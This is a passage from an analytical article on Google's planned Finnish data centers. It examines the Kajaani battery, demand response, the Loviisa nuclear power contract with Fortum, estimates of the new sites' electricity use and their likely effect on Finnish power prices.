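Google's 94 MW battery near Kajaani should start operating in late 2027. Fortum (2026) announced that it will "optimize" the battery, which means deciding when to charge and discharge it and which markets to sell its services in.

Neither company has said how long the battery can run at full power, but other Finnish batteries suggest between one and four hours. Aquila's 50 MW battery in Kotka stores 50 MWh, enough for one hour. The energy company Statkraft will operate two batteries of 110 and 125 MW that can each run for two hours, according to Energy Global's *Statkraft and OX2 sign seven-year battery energy storage agreement in Finland*. A 62.5 MW battery in Rauma stores 231 MWh, enough for almost four hours, and IPP Journal's *Neoen Breaks Ground on Finland's First 4-Hour Battery in Rauma* described it as the first of its kind in the Nordic region.

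| If the Kajaani battery is built like the one in | It stores | Share of a week's use by a 94 MW data center |
|---|---|---|
| Kotka | 94 MWh | 0.6% |
| Statkraft's contract | 188 MWh | 1.2% |
| Rauma | 347 MWh | 2.2% |

Google wrote that the battery will help balance the grid and stabilize prices "during even cold, windless periods". The battery can supply its full 94 MW for only two hours, so a 94 MW data center would need 84 such batteries to run through a windless week. The battery also wouldn't make up for the missing wind power, since 94 MW is about 4% of what Finnish wind farms produce on average.

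It can still be useful within each day of such a week. Electricity usually costs less at night than in the morning and early evening, even when the wind isn't blowing. With a price difference of €300 per MWh, a 188 MWh battery that charged at night and discharged at the peak would earn about €56,000 a day, less about a tenth for the energy lost in charging and discharging. It would also lower the peak slightly for everyone else. Over the week, the battery would use more electricity than it supplied because of those losses.

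Batteries are much better at correcting small, sudden imbalances. Production has to equal consumption at every moment, and when it doesn't, the grid's frequency moves away from its normal 50 hertz. If one of Loviisa's reactors shuts down without warning, about 500 MW disappears and the frequency starts to fall. Fingrid pays plants, batteries and large users to stand ready for this. The fastest reserves react on their own within seconds and stop the fall. Others then raise their output on an automatic signal from Fingrid and bring the frequency back to normal. Slower plants take over within about 15 minutes so that the fast reserves are free again.

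A battery can go from idle to full power in well under a second and rarely has to supply power for long, so an hour of storage has been enough for many projects. Energy-Storage.news' *Aquila and MW storage launch Finland BESS projects* (2024) reports that companies were building batteries in Finland to sell these services in a "large and lucrative" market.

The reserve market may be less lucrative by the time Google's battery starts, because Fingrid needs only a limited amount of reserve and each new battery competes for the same payments. In Energy-Storage.news' *Ib vogt sells 50MW/50MWh ready-to-build BESS project in Finland*, the investment manager Aleksi Lumijärvi spoke of "a race against time" to earn the money before the market is saturated. If that happens, Fortum would have to rely more on price differences within the day. Finland now trades electricity in 15-minute periods, which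 suits a battery because prices can move considerably within an hour.

The battery's owner will also have to pay to use the grid. Since the start of 2026, Fingrid has charged storage owners €94.75 a month for each megawatt of charging capacity and the same for each megawatt of discharging capacity, according to Centrocampista's *Impact assessment of the main grid service fee reform*. If the battery connects directly to Fingrid's grid and the fee stays the same, 94 MW in each direction will cost about €214,000 a year, which four good days of trading at the price difference above would cover.

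Google is also working with its wind suppliers to sell balancing services from their turbines. A turbine can cut its output within seconds by turning its blades out of the wind, which helps when there is too much electricity. It can raise output only if the operator has been holding it back, and it cannot provide balancing in calm weather.

### Cutting demand when electricity is scarce

A data center can also help by using less electricity on request, which the industry calls demand response. When Fingrid or an electricity trader sends a request, the data center's operator postpones non-urgent work or moves it to a data center in another country. Training an AI model or processing uploaded videos can often wait a few hours. Searches and chatbot replies have to run immediately, but servers elsewhere may be able to handle them.

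Even a partial cut in demand could help the grid more than the battery. If a data center drawing 500 MW reduced its demand by a fifth for three hours, it would free 100 MW, or 300 MWh in total. It could do the same the next day without recharging, although the postponed work would add to its demand later. In a cold spell that lasts a week, the operator could postpone some work until the wind returned.

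Google tested temporary reductions in data center power use in Hamina during the energy crisis of 2022–2023, when Finland had lost its electricity imports from Russia and authorities were preparing for possible power cuts. Frances and Vens mentioned the pilot but gave no results, so it is weak evidence of how much a Finnish data center can reduce its use, or for how long. For the new sites, they promised only that Google would work with grid operators to "explore the feasibility" of such reductions.

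Idle servers are expensive, which explains some of the caution. At VTT's figure of €11 million per megawatt for construction, and with Alphabet's 60:40 split between servers and everything else, each megawatt of a data center holds about €16.5 million of servers. If the servers last five years, each megawatt of them loses about €380 in value every hour and uses roughly €50 of electricity. On these rough figures, an operator that would lose the work by stopping has no reason to stop until electricity costs several hundred euros per MWh, which happens in very few hours. Postponing work costs less if the servers have spare time later.

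High prices will therefore produce little flexibility unless somebody pays for it or the rules require it. The Finnish government has considered both. Baltic News' *Finland sets out measures to attract data centres with high value added* summarized a government report saying data centers should bring new generation and help keep the power system running through flexible supply and demand. The report proposed a support scheme for fossil-free flexibility to deal with shortages and price spikes. The consultancy AFRY has argued that flexible data centers could provide the relief the market needs in exceptional situations, and that restricting investment would be an unreasonable way to control prices.

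Tuomela fears that data centers will keep running while only households cut back. Nothing Google has published rules that out. The company could address this concern by agreeing with Fingrid on how many megawatts it will give up on request, for how many hours, and what happens if it refuses.

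## The contract for nuclear power from Loviisa

Google has contracted with Fortum for electricity from the Loviisa nuclear plant on Finland's southeastern coast. The plant runs day and night, whatever the weather. From 2030 the contract will cover about 4 TWh a year, more than twice what all of Google's Finnish wind farms are likely to supply. Google's president, Ruth Porat, called the contract the company's first nuclear energy deal outside the United States, Lehto reported.

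Loviisa has supplied Finland with electricity since the 1970s, so the contract helps meet the new data centers' demand only if the plant would otherwise have closed early or produced less.

### The plant and its new license

Loviisa was Finland's first nuclear power plant. It has two VVER-440 reactors, a Soviet design in which the fuel heats water under so much pressure that it can't boil. This water heats a second circuit, where steam forms and drives the turbines. Seawater then cools the steam back into water. Fortum owns the whole plant and employs about 580 people there.

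Loviisa's two reactors started up in 1977 and 1980. Each can produce 507 MW, and together they generate about 8 TWh a year, or 90% of what they would produce if they ran at full power all year. This is roughly 10% of Finland's electricity. The country used 64.8 TWh in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fingrid (2026).

Loviisa's previous operating licenses ran until the end of 2027 for one reactor and 2030 for the other. Fortum applied in March 2022 to run both until the end of 2050, and the government agreed in February 2023. The economy ministry argued that Loviisa makes Finland's electricity supply more secure and helps lower prices, according to World Nuclear News' *Fortum granted licence extension for Loviisa*. The license allows but doesn't require Fortum to keep the plant running, and many parts will wear out before 2050.

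### What Google is buying

The contract runs for 22 years, from 2028 to 2049. It starts just after the older reactor's previous license would have expired and ends a year before the new one does. Google will buy a smaller, undisclosed amount in 2028 and 2029, then half the plant's capacity from 2030. If the plant keeps running at 90% of its maximum, Google's half comes to:

| | Plant's capacity | Google's half | Energy per year |
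|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,014 MW | 507 MW | 4.0 TWh |
| With the uprate planned for 2028 | 1,052 MW | 526 MW | 4.1 TWh |
| With the further uprate Fortum expects | 1,062 MW | 531 MW | 4.2 TWh |

These figures are maximums. Roschier's *Fortum and Google sign 22-year nuclear power PPA* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised Fortum, gives the volume for 2030–2049 as "up to 50%". At 50%, Google would buy about 84 TWh over those 20 years.

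Everything the plant produces goes into the common grid, as Fortum's chief executive, Markus Rauramo, said in Demokraatti's *Fortumin Rauramo iloitsee Googlen investoinnista* (2026). The contract can therefore cover the three northern sites, hundreds of kilometers away, just as it covers Hamina, about 55 km from Loviisa.

If the contract price is fixed, Google loses about €42 million a year for every €10 per MWh that the market price is below it, and Fortum forgoes the same amount for every €10 that the market price is above it.

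Google and Fortum have not disclosed the price, whether it rises with inflation, or what happens when a reactor stops for refueling or repairs. With one reactor off, the uprated plant would produce about 530 MW. If Google has bought half of the plant's output, it would get 265 MW and have to find the rest elsewhere. If it has bought a fixed 530 MW, Fortum would have to deliver all of the plant's remaining output or buy replacement power. A fixed amount would be much more useful to Google but much riskier for Fortum.

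### Why Fortum wants a steady income

A nuclear plant's running costs barely change with the price of electricity. The owner must still pay for staff, maintenance and safety work when prices fall, and stopping the reactors saves little on fuel. The owner's profit therefore depends heavily on the market price, which has varied widely.

In a July call with analysts, Fortum (2026) reported that the market price in the Finnish and Swedish areas where it sells power averaged €53.1 per MWh in the second quarter, twice the €26.4 of a year earlier. The first-quarter average was €85.7, according to Quartr's *Fortum (FORTUM) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

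Suppose that each of these prices lasted a whole year, that Loviisa produced 8 TWh, and that Google paid €50 per MWh for half of it:

| Market price per MWh | Plant's income without a contract | Plant's income with half sold at €50 |
|---|---|---|
| €26.4 | €211 million | €306 million |
| €53.1 | €425 million | €412 million |
| €85.7 | €686 million | €543 million |

The contract halves the difference in income between the best and worst years, which would otherwise be €475 million. Fortum gives up some profit when electricity prices are high so that it can pay for the plant more easily when they are low.

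Fortum already does this for the near future by hedging, which means agreeing in advance on a price for electricity it will produce later. Its hedges work well over short periods. Rauramo told the analysts that Fortum achieved a price of €55 per MWh in the first half of both 2025 and 2026, although market prices were about twice as high in 2026.

Fortum has hedged much less for later years. At the end of September 2026, it had hedged about 70% of its expected Nordic sales for 2027 and 45% for 2028, both at €42 per MWh, according to Fortum's *Financial outlook* (2026), part of its third-quarter report. At the end of 2025, it had hedged about 19% of its production for the next ten years, a share it wants to raise above 25% by the end of 2028. A new turbine takes decades to pay for itself, so a hedge for 2028 does little to reassure anyone deciding whether to buy one.

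At full volume, Google's contract covers about 9% of the 47 TWh that Fortum's nuclear, hydro and wind plants produce in a normal year. If Fortum replaces its older contracts as they expire, Google's should account for about 8 percentage points of the ten-year hedge by the end of 2028, more than the whole increase Fortum was aiming for.

### What the contract is worth to Fortum

Fortum expects the contract to raise its return on net assets by about 1.4 percentage points once Google is buying half the plant's capacity. This ratio compares yearly operating profit with the value of the assets used to earn it. The return was 11.0% in the twelve months to June 2026, and Fortum's target is 14%, so the contract would close almost half the gap.

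The 1.4 points allow a rough guess at the secret price. Fortum uses an operating profit of €930 million as the baseline for its savings plan. If that profit corresponds to a return of 11%, Fortum's net assets are about €8.5 billion, and 1.4% of that is €118 million a year. Divided by the 4.2 TWh that Google buys, this comes to €28 per MWh. If Fortum compared the contract with selling the same power at its current hedge price of €42, Google would be paying around €70.

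The comparison is the weak point, because Fortum didn't say what it assumed would happen without the contract. If it expected lower market prices in the 2030s, or expected to close part of the plant, Google's price could be well below €70. But Fortum wrote that the contract reflects "long-term customer value rather than short-term market pricing", which suggests that Google is paying more than the market price. Fortum's shares rose 15.5% that day, to their highest level in four and a half years, so investors evidently thought it had made a good deal.

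### What remains to be done at the plant

Fortum estimates that keeping Loviisa running will take about €1 billion of investment between 2023 and 2050. When it signed with Google, it had approved €300 million of this but had not yet decided on the other €700 million or on about 80% of the projects. It had separately invested some €300 million in the plant during the five years before it received the new license. It spent about €50 million in 2024 and €70 million in 2025.

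The largest project in the turbine hall modernization is a rebuild of the plant's eight low-pressure turbines, which extract the last useful energy from the steam before it reaches the seawater-cooled condensers. The Czech company Doosan Škoda Power is replacing their housings and internal parts. More efficient turbines generate more electricity from the same steam, so the reactors don't have to run hotter.

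The 38 MW uprate comes from this work. Fortum will finish it in stages by 2028, during the annual maintenance stops, World Nuclear News' *Upgrading of Loviisa turbine island begins* reported in August 2026. Crews are also replacing the turbines' control systems and the main seawater pumps. Fortum said that some parts are near the end of their service life, and that geopolitics has made it uncertain whether some original suppliers will keep providing spare parts and support. Fortum would therefore have needed to do much of this work even if it had not wanted to produce more electricity.

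The uprate adds about 0.3 TWh a year, or 7 TWh by 2050. Fortum expects the Google contract to enable another 10 MW, or about 0.08 TWh a year. It did not say how or when it will get the extra output.

### Would Loviisa have closed without Google?

In the announcement, Fortum wrote that the plant could not continue beyond 2030 without "the lifetime extension investment program". Frances and Vens, the energy strategists at Google, made the same claim in almost the same words. Fortum had begun the program before it signed with Google.

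Fortum's license and turbine order for Loviisa were both older than its contract with Google, but Demokraatti reported that Fortum had agreed with Google to keep the plant running until 2050 and that the 38 MW uprate was part of the deal. Fortum encouraged this misunderstanding by writing in its announcement that the contract provides the "long-term revenue certainty it needs to continue operating" the plant. On the same day, World Nuclear News' *Google signs up for electricity from Finnish nuclear power plant* (2026) correctly described the uprate as already under way.

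Fortum had gone far with the lifetime extension on its own before it announced the contract. It applied for the extension four and a half years before the announcement, and already estimated the cost at about €1 billion. In May 2024 it ordered the turbine work, and Fortum (2024) described that order as one of the investments related to the lifetime extension. Fortum would hardly have arranged to rebuild all eight turbines by 2028 if it had expected to shut the plant down in 2030.

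Still, the contract may have made a difference. Fortum already had a license and had ordered new turbines, but it had yet to make most of the decisions. If prices had stayed near €26 for several years, it could have postponed projects, closed one reactor early or run both until an expensive part failed. At an assumed price of €50, Google would pay about €210 million a year, so less than three and a half years of payments would equal the entire €700 million. Few other customers could promise that much for two decades, and the futures market can't replace them, because traders rarely lock in electricity prices more than a few years ahead.

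There are stronger reasons to think Fortum would have kept the plant open anyway. The remaining investment is small for the amount of electricity it secures. If Fortum spent the €700 million all at once and wanted to earn it back over 20 years with a yearly return of 14%, it would need about €106 million a year, or €13 per MWh. At its hedge price of €42 per MWh, that would leave €29 for fuel, staff, maintenance and waste. Fortum did not give Loviisa's running costs with the announcement, but €29 should be enough to cover them, since the plant's construction was paid off long ago.

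Fortum could also have been fully committed to the extension while leaving most of the individual projects undecided, because the program runs until 2050. A pump that will wear out in 2041, for example, does not need a decision in 2026.

Fortum did not lack money either. It had €6.7 billion in cash and unused credit at the end of September 2026, according to Quartr's *Fortum (FORTUM) investor relations material* (2026), a computer-generated summary of the company's reports and presentations. Fortum also expects Nordic electricity demand to grow from 395 TWh in 2023 to 550 TWh in 2030. That forecast gives it good reason to keep a working plant, although data centers like Google's are an important part of the expected growth.

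Google was probably not the only possible buyer. In November 2025 Fortum told investors that it wanted to sell more of its power through long contracts with industrial customers, according to Quartr's *Fortum (FORTUM) Investor Day 2025 summary* (2025). Without Google, Fortum might have needed several smaller contracts to sell the same volume, perhaps at lower prices.

The Finnish government would also have had a motive to oppose closing Loviisa, and some influence over the decision, if Fortum had proposed it. The plant supplies a tenth of the country's electricity, and the government granted the license because it wanted that electricity. The state also owns most of Fortum.

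Fortum's statements since September give little sign that the contract has changed the company's plans. In July, Fortum expected committed capital spending of €2.0 billion for 2026–2030, including €750 million for growth and €250 million a year for maintenance. All three figures were the same in its third-quarter report of 28 October, seven weeks after it announced the contract. This is weak evidence, because Fortum had said in September that it would decide on each Loviisa investment separately, and some may come after 2030. But if a large set of urgent projects had depended only on the contract, the total would probably have started to rise.

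How much electricity the contract adds therefore depends on how likely Loviisa was to close without it. Suppose the only alternatives were running the whole plant and closing it, and that the contract removes the risk of closure entirely. The table gives the average extra production, including the new 10 MW, and compares it with the 4.2 TWh a year that Google will buy:

| Chance that the plant would have closed without the contract | Average extra electricity per year | Share of Google's purchase |
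|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 TWh | 2% |
| 5% | 0.5 TWh | 12% |
| 10% | 0.9 TWh | 22% |
| 25% | 2.2 TWh | 51% |
| 50% | 4.2 TWh | 100% |

The contract would add as much electricity as Google buys only if Loviisa had about an even chance of closing without it. That is very unlikely, given the license, the turbine order and the low cost of the remaining work. A chance of 5% to 10% seems more realistic, which would mean the contract adds between an eighth and a quarter of the electricity Google buys.

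The contract probably matters more for keeping the reactors running in the 2040s than in the early 2030s. The license already allows both reactors to run, and the new turbines will be in place by 2028. But by 2040 the plant will be over 60 years old, and further repairs will have fewer years to pay for themselves. With half the plant's output sold until the end of 2049, Fortum will find it easier to justify a costly repair in, say, 2043. Keeping the plant running would benefit Finland, but that benefit would come long after the new data centers had started using electricity.

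Porat's phrase "bring your own power" therefore describes the Loviisa contract poorly. Google is mostly paying for power that Finland already had, and its new servers will add to electricity demand. The effect on prices depends mainly on how much new generating capacity companies build.

Most of what Google buys from Loviisa can't be counted as new supply, but Google has a better claim to have reduced the risk of losing the plant. Aris Karcanias, its energy director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that supporting the extension helps prevent the loss of a large amount of capacity in southern Finland. That loss is unlikely, but it would be serious for the country because nobody could quickly replace 1,000 MW of steady production near Helsinki. Paying to make it even less likely can be worthwhile as a form of insurance.

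### What the companies promised about new reactors

Besides the contract, Google and Fortum signed a memorandum of understanding about new nuclear and renewable power, batteries and pumped hydro. They agreed to look for business models that would make new reactors at Loviisa more competitive. They will also consider whether Google could build future data centers on land that Fortum is preparing for large electricity users, and whether Fortum could manage some of Google's energy contracts.

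Fortum wrote that the parties had "structured the agreement" so that new low-carbon production will follow as demand for AI services grows. The companies have disclosed no number of megawatts, date or penalty that would make this promise binding. They describe plans to explore and identify possibilities for new reactors, but Fortum has not agreed to build one and Google has not agreed to buy electricity from one.

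Rauramo said in September that Fortum had acquired 300 hectares at Loviisa, with room for several reactors, and had applied to the Swedish government's nuclear program. Building several reactors costs less per unit than building one because they share costs and the builders learn from the first, according to Quartr's *Fortum (FORTUM) Status Update summary*.

Fortum has concluded that a new reactor requires customers who commit to buying the power, other investors, a way to share the risks, and very good project management. Google could be such a customer and perhaps an investor. The risk of delay is harder to deal with. Finland's newest reactor, Olkiluoto 3, took almost 18 years from the start of construction to regular production.

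A long contract for a reactor that hasn't been built would have a much stronger claim to additionality than the one for Loviisa's existing reactors, since no bank or shareholder has to finance the new plant until a buyer signs. But a new reactor couldn't supply the data centers that Google plans to build in 2027 and 2028. Rauramo said that solar power takes about a year and a half to build and wind about two and a half years. Fortum has about 8 GW of renewable projects in permitting in the Nordic countries and wants 1.2 GW of them ready to build by the end of 2028. A wind farm that became ready to build in late 2028 would start producing power around the middle of 2031.

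In investor material dated 29 October and summarized by Quartr, Fortum said it was still exploring new reactors, renewables, batteries, pumped hydro and data center sites with Google under the memorandum. Fortum had identified land for data centers with a combined power of about 5 GW, roughly five times the capacity of the Loviisa plant.

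## How much electricity the data centers will use, and what it does to prices

Google long kept the power demand of its Finnish data centers secret, even in its environmental impact assessment (EIA) filings. In the EIA program for Kajaani, Tuike Finland wrote only that demand would be significant on Finland's scale and left the details for the later EIA report. Google has since become more open, partly because LVV requested the information. Halkka (2026) reported the request in November in *LVV vaati Googlea paljastamaan datakeskustensa sähköntehon*, adding that LVV now wants figures from all data center operators. Halkka's magazine, Suomen Luonto, learned of the request by filing an information request.

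Fingrid has to know the size of a load before connecting it, so the secrecy mainly affected residents, politicians and other electricity users. They had to comment on the projects without knowing how much power the data centers would need.

Earlier public documents and cost figures allow a rough estimate of electricity demand. The estimate doesn't use Google's newly disclosed figures, which should replace it wherever they differ.

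### From backup generators to megawatts

The plans for Vaala give the best clue to how much electricity the data centers will use. Google wants to put up to four server buildings there, with backup generators that can burn fuel at a combined rate of up to 1,500 MW, Salmela reported. At 40% efficiency, the generators would produce 600 MW of electricity. Operators usually install more generators than they need in case some fail. If a fifth of these are spares, the four buildings could draw 480 MW at their peak, or 120 MW each.

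Data centers normally run below their peak. Tuike Finland expects Kajaani to need 60–85% of its maximum power in normal operation, with little variation over the day or the year. The table applies the same percentages to all three northern sites and assumes that all the buildings are as large as those in Vaala:

| Buildings in use | Peak demand | Normal demand | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
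| One at each northern site | 360 MW | 220–310 MW | 1.9–2.7 TWh |
| All four in Vaala | 480 MW | 290–410 MW | 2.5–3.6 TWh |
| All eight in Kajaani | 960 MW | 580–820 MW | 5.0–7.1 TWh |
| All nine in Muhos | 1,080 MW | 650–920 MW | 5.7–8.0 TWh |
| All 21 | 2,520 MW | 1,510–2,140 MW | 13–19 TWh |

The figure in the last row is about a fifth of Finland's current electricity use. Google is unlikely to reach that level before the late 2030s, since Kajaani alone will take at least six years to build.

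Two other figures are consistent with a similar size. The water that Tuike Finland planned to use for cooling in Kajaani could cool a data center of about 1,000 MW, and the students in Oulu assumed 500–1,000 MW for Muhos.

The estimate could also be too high. The 1,500 MW is a maximum that Google may never install. The largest data center planned anywhere in Finland in June 2026 was 560 MW by Manner's count, although Google's figures were still secret then. Google's six or seven buildings in Hamina have about 142 MW of capacity, or 20–24 MW each, so a new building would have to draw at least five times as much to reach 120 MW. Modern AI servers do use far more power in the same space, but 21 buildings like those in Hamina would draw only 430–500 MW in total.

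### What €13 billion buys, and Kaleva's lower estimate

Google's €13 billion will pay for only part of this. *Google varautuu laajentamaan Vaalan datakeskuksen nelinkertaiseksi nopeasti* (Salmela and Kallio, 2026) reported that Google is preparing to expand the Vaala data center to four times its size, which would bring further construction projects worth billions. This suggests Google will start with one building in Vaala and decide on the other three later.

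TikTok's budget in Kouvola gave an impossibly wide range for the capacity that €13 billion could buy. Two other comparisons narrow it down:

- VTT's construction cost, combined with Alphabet's split between servers and everything else, comes to about €27.5 million per megawatt. At that price, €13 billion buys about 470 MW.
- If Google's 142 MW in Hamina cost between €3.5 billion and €4.5 billion, without or with the extra €1 billion it announced in 2024, €13 billion buys 410–530 MW.

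Both results could be too high. The newest AI chips cost more per megawatt than the servers Google bought for Hamina ten years ago, and part of the €13 billion may pay for land preparation and substations that only later buildings will use. With 470 MW of capacity running at 60–85%, the plan would add 280–400 MW of demand, or 2.5–3.5 TWh a year, which is 3–4% of Finland's electricity use.

Two days after the announcement, *Googlen datakeskukset kuluttavat yllättävän vähän sähköä, kertoo Kalevan teettämä laskelma* (Kallio, 2026) reported a lower estimate, commissioned by the newspaper Kaleva. The new server halls at all four sites might use only half as much electricity as the Tornio steelworks, one of the country's largest consumers. If the steelworks uses 2.5–3 TWh a year, half of that is 1.3–1.5 TWh, an average of 140–170 MW. Google would then roughly double its current capacity in Finland.

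Kaleva's estimate is probably low. If it were right, Google would be spending about three times what it put into Hamina to add about the same capacity. Kallio had to work out the demand indirectly because Google hadn't published exact figures, and the size of Vaala's generators became public only three weeks later. An estimate based on data centers like Hamina would not have included the extra power the new buildings may draw.

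The two estimates are still of the same order. If all 21 buildings planned for the north are built, they could use much more electricity than either estimate, around ten times as much as Kaleva expected. The claims that Google will use "half a steelworks" and "a fifth of Finland's electricity" may both be reasonable, but for different stages of the project.

### How one more data center changes the price

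Finland's wholesale electricity price comes from an auction held the day before delivery. Producers offer electricity at the lowest price they will accept, and the exchange takes the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet demand. The most expensive accepted offer sets the price for everyone. If that offer is €150 per megawatt-hour, a wind farm that would have sold for €5 also gets €150.

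The effect of a new data center therefore depends on which plant has to supply the last megawatts. The following figures are invented, but they resemble the Finnish system in size. Each column shows how many megawatts are available in one hour:

| Source | Asking price per MWh | Windy, mild hour | Ordinary hour | Cold, still hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | €5 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Nuclear | €10 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
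| Plants that also produce district heat | €40 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Hydropower | €60 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Imports | €150 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Gas turbines, and factories paid to stop | €500 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| **Demand before the data center** | | 9,000 | 9,500 | 12,000 |
| **Price before** | | €10 | €60 | €150 |
| **Price with 500 MW more demand** | | €10 | €60 | €500 |

In the windy hour, wind farms and nuclear plants can supply 10,000 MW, so another 500 MW of demand makes no difference to the price. In the cold, still hour, all the sources up to and including imports can supply 12,300 MW. That is enough for 12,000 MW of demand, but the extra 500 MW raises demand to 12,500 MW. The last 200 MW has to come from the most expensive group, and the price more than triples for every buyer in the country.

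Real prices move in smaller steps because there are hundreds of offers at slightly different prices, so a new data center usually raises the price a little even in an ordinary hour. Hydropower also links prices in different hours, because reservoir owners save water for hours when they expect higher prices and base their asking price on what the water could be worth later. If a data center uses surplus wind power that would otherwise have let them save water, less water is left for the next cold spell.

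Imports are the uncertain part of any such calculation. Finland imports the electricity it lacks from Sweden, but the lines from Sweden are already fully used and a new one would take six or seven years, according to Manner. When it is cold and windless in Finland, it is often cold in Sweden too, so the price of imports rises when Finland needs more of them.

Households whose contracts follow the exchange price pay more as soon as these hours occur. Those with fixed-price contracts pay nothing extra until the contract runs out, when the seller includes the higher expected average price in its next offer.

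### The AFRY study

In 2025 the Finnish government commissioned a study from the consultancy AFRY on how planned data centers would affect the economy and the electricity system. Data centers were using roughly 300 MW at the time. If their consumption reached about 2,500 MW by 2030, the average yearly price of electricity would be about 10% higher, according to EnergyMarketPrice's *The swift growth of data centers in Finland* (2025), which summarized a report by the broadcaster Yle.

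The 10% increase would occur even if electricity production grew at a similar pace. Most of it would come from very few hours. Demand from data centers could push the price above 50 cents per kWh for about 100 hours a year, and the price could reach 90 cents in around 30 of those hours.

Those 100 hours alone can account for the whole increase, even if prices barely change during the other 99% of the year. Suppose the price in all 100 hours would be 20 cents per kWh without the new data centers, but with them it is 50 cents in 70 of the hours and 90 cents in the other 30. The average for those hours rises by 42 cents, from 20 to 62. Spread over the 8,760 hours of the year, that is 0.48 cents per kWh, or just under 10% of the recent average of about 5 cents before tax.

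This also explains how prices can rise even when production keeps up with consumption. If most of the new production is wind power, it can match the data centers' use over a whole year but still fall short in the hours when power is scarce. In the invented system above, wind farms that added 1,200 MW in the windy hour would add only 60 MW in the cold one. The country would still have less than the 12,500 MW it needed, and the price would stay at €500.

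AFRY's 10% increase applies if data centers mostly keep running during the peaks. AFRY noted that operators could soften the increase by cutting consumption or by using their own batteries and backup generators. If they all reduced their use sharply in the 100 most expensive hours, they would give up about 1% of their yearly operation, and much of the increase would disappear.

Backup generators could do part of that work. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kWh of energy, which yields 4 kWh of electricity at 40% efficiency. At €1.20 per liter, the fuel costs 30 cents per kWh of electricity, less than the market price in any of AFRY's 100 hours. Finnish emission limits for such generators apply only above 500 hours of use a year, and Tuike Finland expects to stay far below that. But it planned the generators only for tests and emergencies, with a day's fuel on site. Neighbors would have good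 reason to object if a whole site ran on diesel for 100 hours every winter. Renewable diesel, which Tuike Finland wants to use where possible, would reduce fossil carbon dioxide emissions but not the noise.

Cutting computing work is the cleaner option, and at AFRY's prices the savings would roughly cover the cost. If Google cut 350 MW of new demand for the 100 hours, at an average price of 62 cents per kWh, it would save about €22 million on electricity or earn that much by reselling power it had already contracted. Its idle servers would lose about €18 million in value during those hours, assuming they last five years. This comparison leaves out the income from customers whose work Google couldn't postpone, and losing that income could easily make the cut unprofitable.

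In May 2026, Manner asked a large cloud company whether it could reduce consumption when the national grid had trouble delivering enough electricity. The company answered, "We don't have the incentive to do that". Manner didn't name the company, so the answer isn't evidence about Google in particular. But it suggests that AFRY was right not to assume that operators would help without being paid or required to.

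### What a household would pay

AFRY's 10% is for an increase of about 2,200 MW by the whole industry. The €13 billion plan, at 280–400 MW, makes up 13–18% of that. The table shares out the price increase in proportion, starting from 5 cents per kWh and leaving out value-added tax:

| Household | Use per year | Cost of AFRY's full 10% | Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small apartment | 2,000 kWh | €10 | €1–2 |
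| House without electric heating | 5,000 kWh | €25 | €3–5 |
| House with electric heating | 20,000 kWh | €100 | €13–18 |

Kallio concluded that Google would raise the price for everyone, but probably by so little that an ordinary consumer might not notice. These figures support that conclusion for the first phase, even though they are based on about twice as much demand as Kaleva assumed. If Google built all 21 buildings in the north and nothing else changed, its share would grow to 7–10%, as much as AFRY expected from nearly the whole industry.

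Dividing the price increase among data centers in proportion to their electricity use understates the effect of the last ones to connect. The first few hundred megawatts of demand may use up the cheap imports, so that the next few hundred need more expensive power from gas turbines. Every developer can truthfully say that its own project has a small effect on prices, even if the combined effect is large.

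The average also understates the added cost for electrically heated homes with contracts that follow the exchange price. The expensive hours are cold ones, when such a house might draw 5 kW instead of its yearly average of 2.3 kW. Over AFRY's 100 hours it would use 500 kWh and, at 42 cents more per kWh, cost €210 extra to run, twice the amount calculated from the average. The owner can avoid some of this by heating water at night or burning wood, which is what critics mean when they say households will be the ones to adapt.

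A 10% price rise on 80 TWh would cost Finnish consumers about €400 million a year. The €13 billion plan would account for about €50–75 million of that, which is several times the yearly grid saving that Baringa's study implies for a northern site of this size. Most of the money would go to the owners of existing power plants, including Fortum and the cities that own energy companies. Some of it would therefore return to the public as dividends, but not to the same people or in the same amounts.

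### Google's load against its contracts

Frances and Vens wrote that Google was adding carbon-free supply so that its new demand "does not contribute to higher power prices for Finnish households". They said expert modeling had informed the choice of supply but gave no results from it. They did describe a study by Baringa, but it compares two locations for a data center and doesn't test Google's promise about prices.

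On paper, Google has bought enough electricity for its €13 billion plan. The table compares its contracts from 2030 with its demand, including the roughly 142 MW that Hamina can already draw:

| | Energy per year | In a cold, windless hour |
|---|---|---|
| Loviisa contract | 4.0–4.2 TWh | About 530 MW |
| Wind contracts | 1.3–1.9 TWh | About 0 MW |
| Battery near Kajaani | None | 94 MW for a few hours |
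| **Contracts in total** | **5.3–6.1 TWh** | **About 530 MW, briefly 620 MW** |
| Demand: Hamina today plus the €13 billion plan | 3.7–4.8 TWh | 430–540 MW |
| Demand: Hamina today plus all 21 northern buildings | 14–20 TWh | 1,650–2,280 MW |

As long as both of Loviisa's reactors are running, the contracts supply more electricity than the first phase needs over the year and, because nuclear output is steady, roughly enough in the worst hour. For all 21 buildings, the same contracts would cover between a quarter and two-fifths of the yearly demand, and Google would be more than 1,000 MW short in a windless hour.

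But a contract that protects Google from high prices doesn't protect other buyers. If the data center in the invented system buys 500 MW of the nuclear power in advance, everyone else still needs 12,000 MW in the cold hour, and only 11,800 MW is left at €150 or less. The gas turbines still have to run, and the price is still €500. The price would be the same without the contract, because a contract changes who pays whom but not total supply or demand.

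What could hold prices down is new supply. Measured that way, Google's contracts offer much less:

- Loviisa was likely to keep running anyway, and by the earlier estimate the contract adds perhaps 0.5 to 0.9 TWh a year.
- The two wind farms in the announcement have been running since 2025.
- The battery is new and can deliver 94 MW in the most expensive hours of a day, but only after taking slightly more from the grid at other times.

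The data centers will add 2.5–3.5 TWh of demand a year. In a cold, windless hour, the only supply certain to be new is the battery and the extra 10 MW that Fortum expects from Loviisa. Together they provide a little over 100 MW, compared with 280–400 MW of new demand. The battery runs out after a few hours, leaving only the 10 MW.

The supply Google has named so far is therefore not enough to keep its promise that the data centers won't raise prices, though the increase in the first years will probably be small. Google's case would be stronger if Loviisa had really been about to close, since losing 1,000 MW of steady production would raise prices far more than the new data centers will. Frances and Vens relied on that comparison when they wrote that extending the plant's life avoids potential price increases for all grid users.

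### The critics' case and the reply
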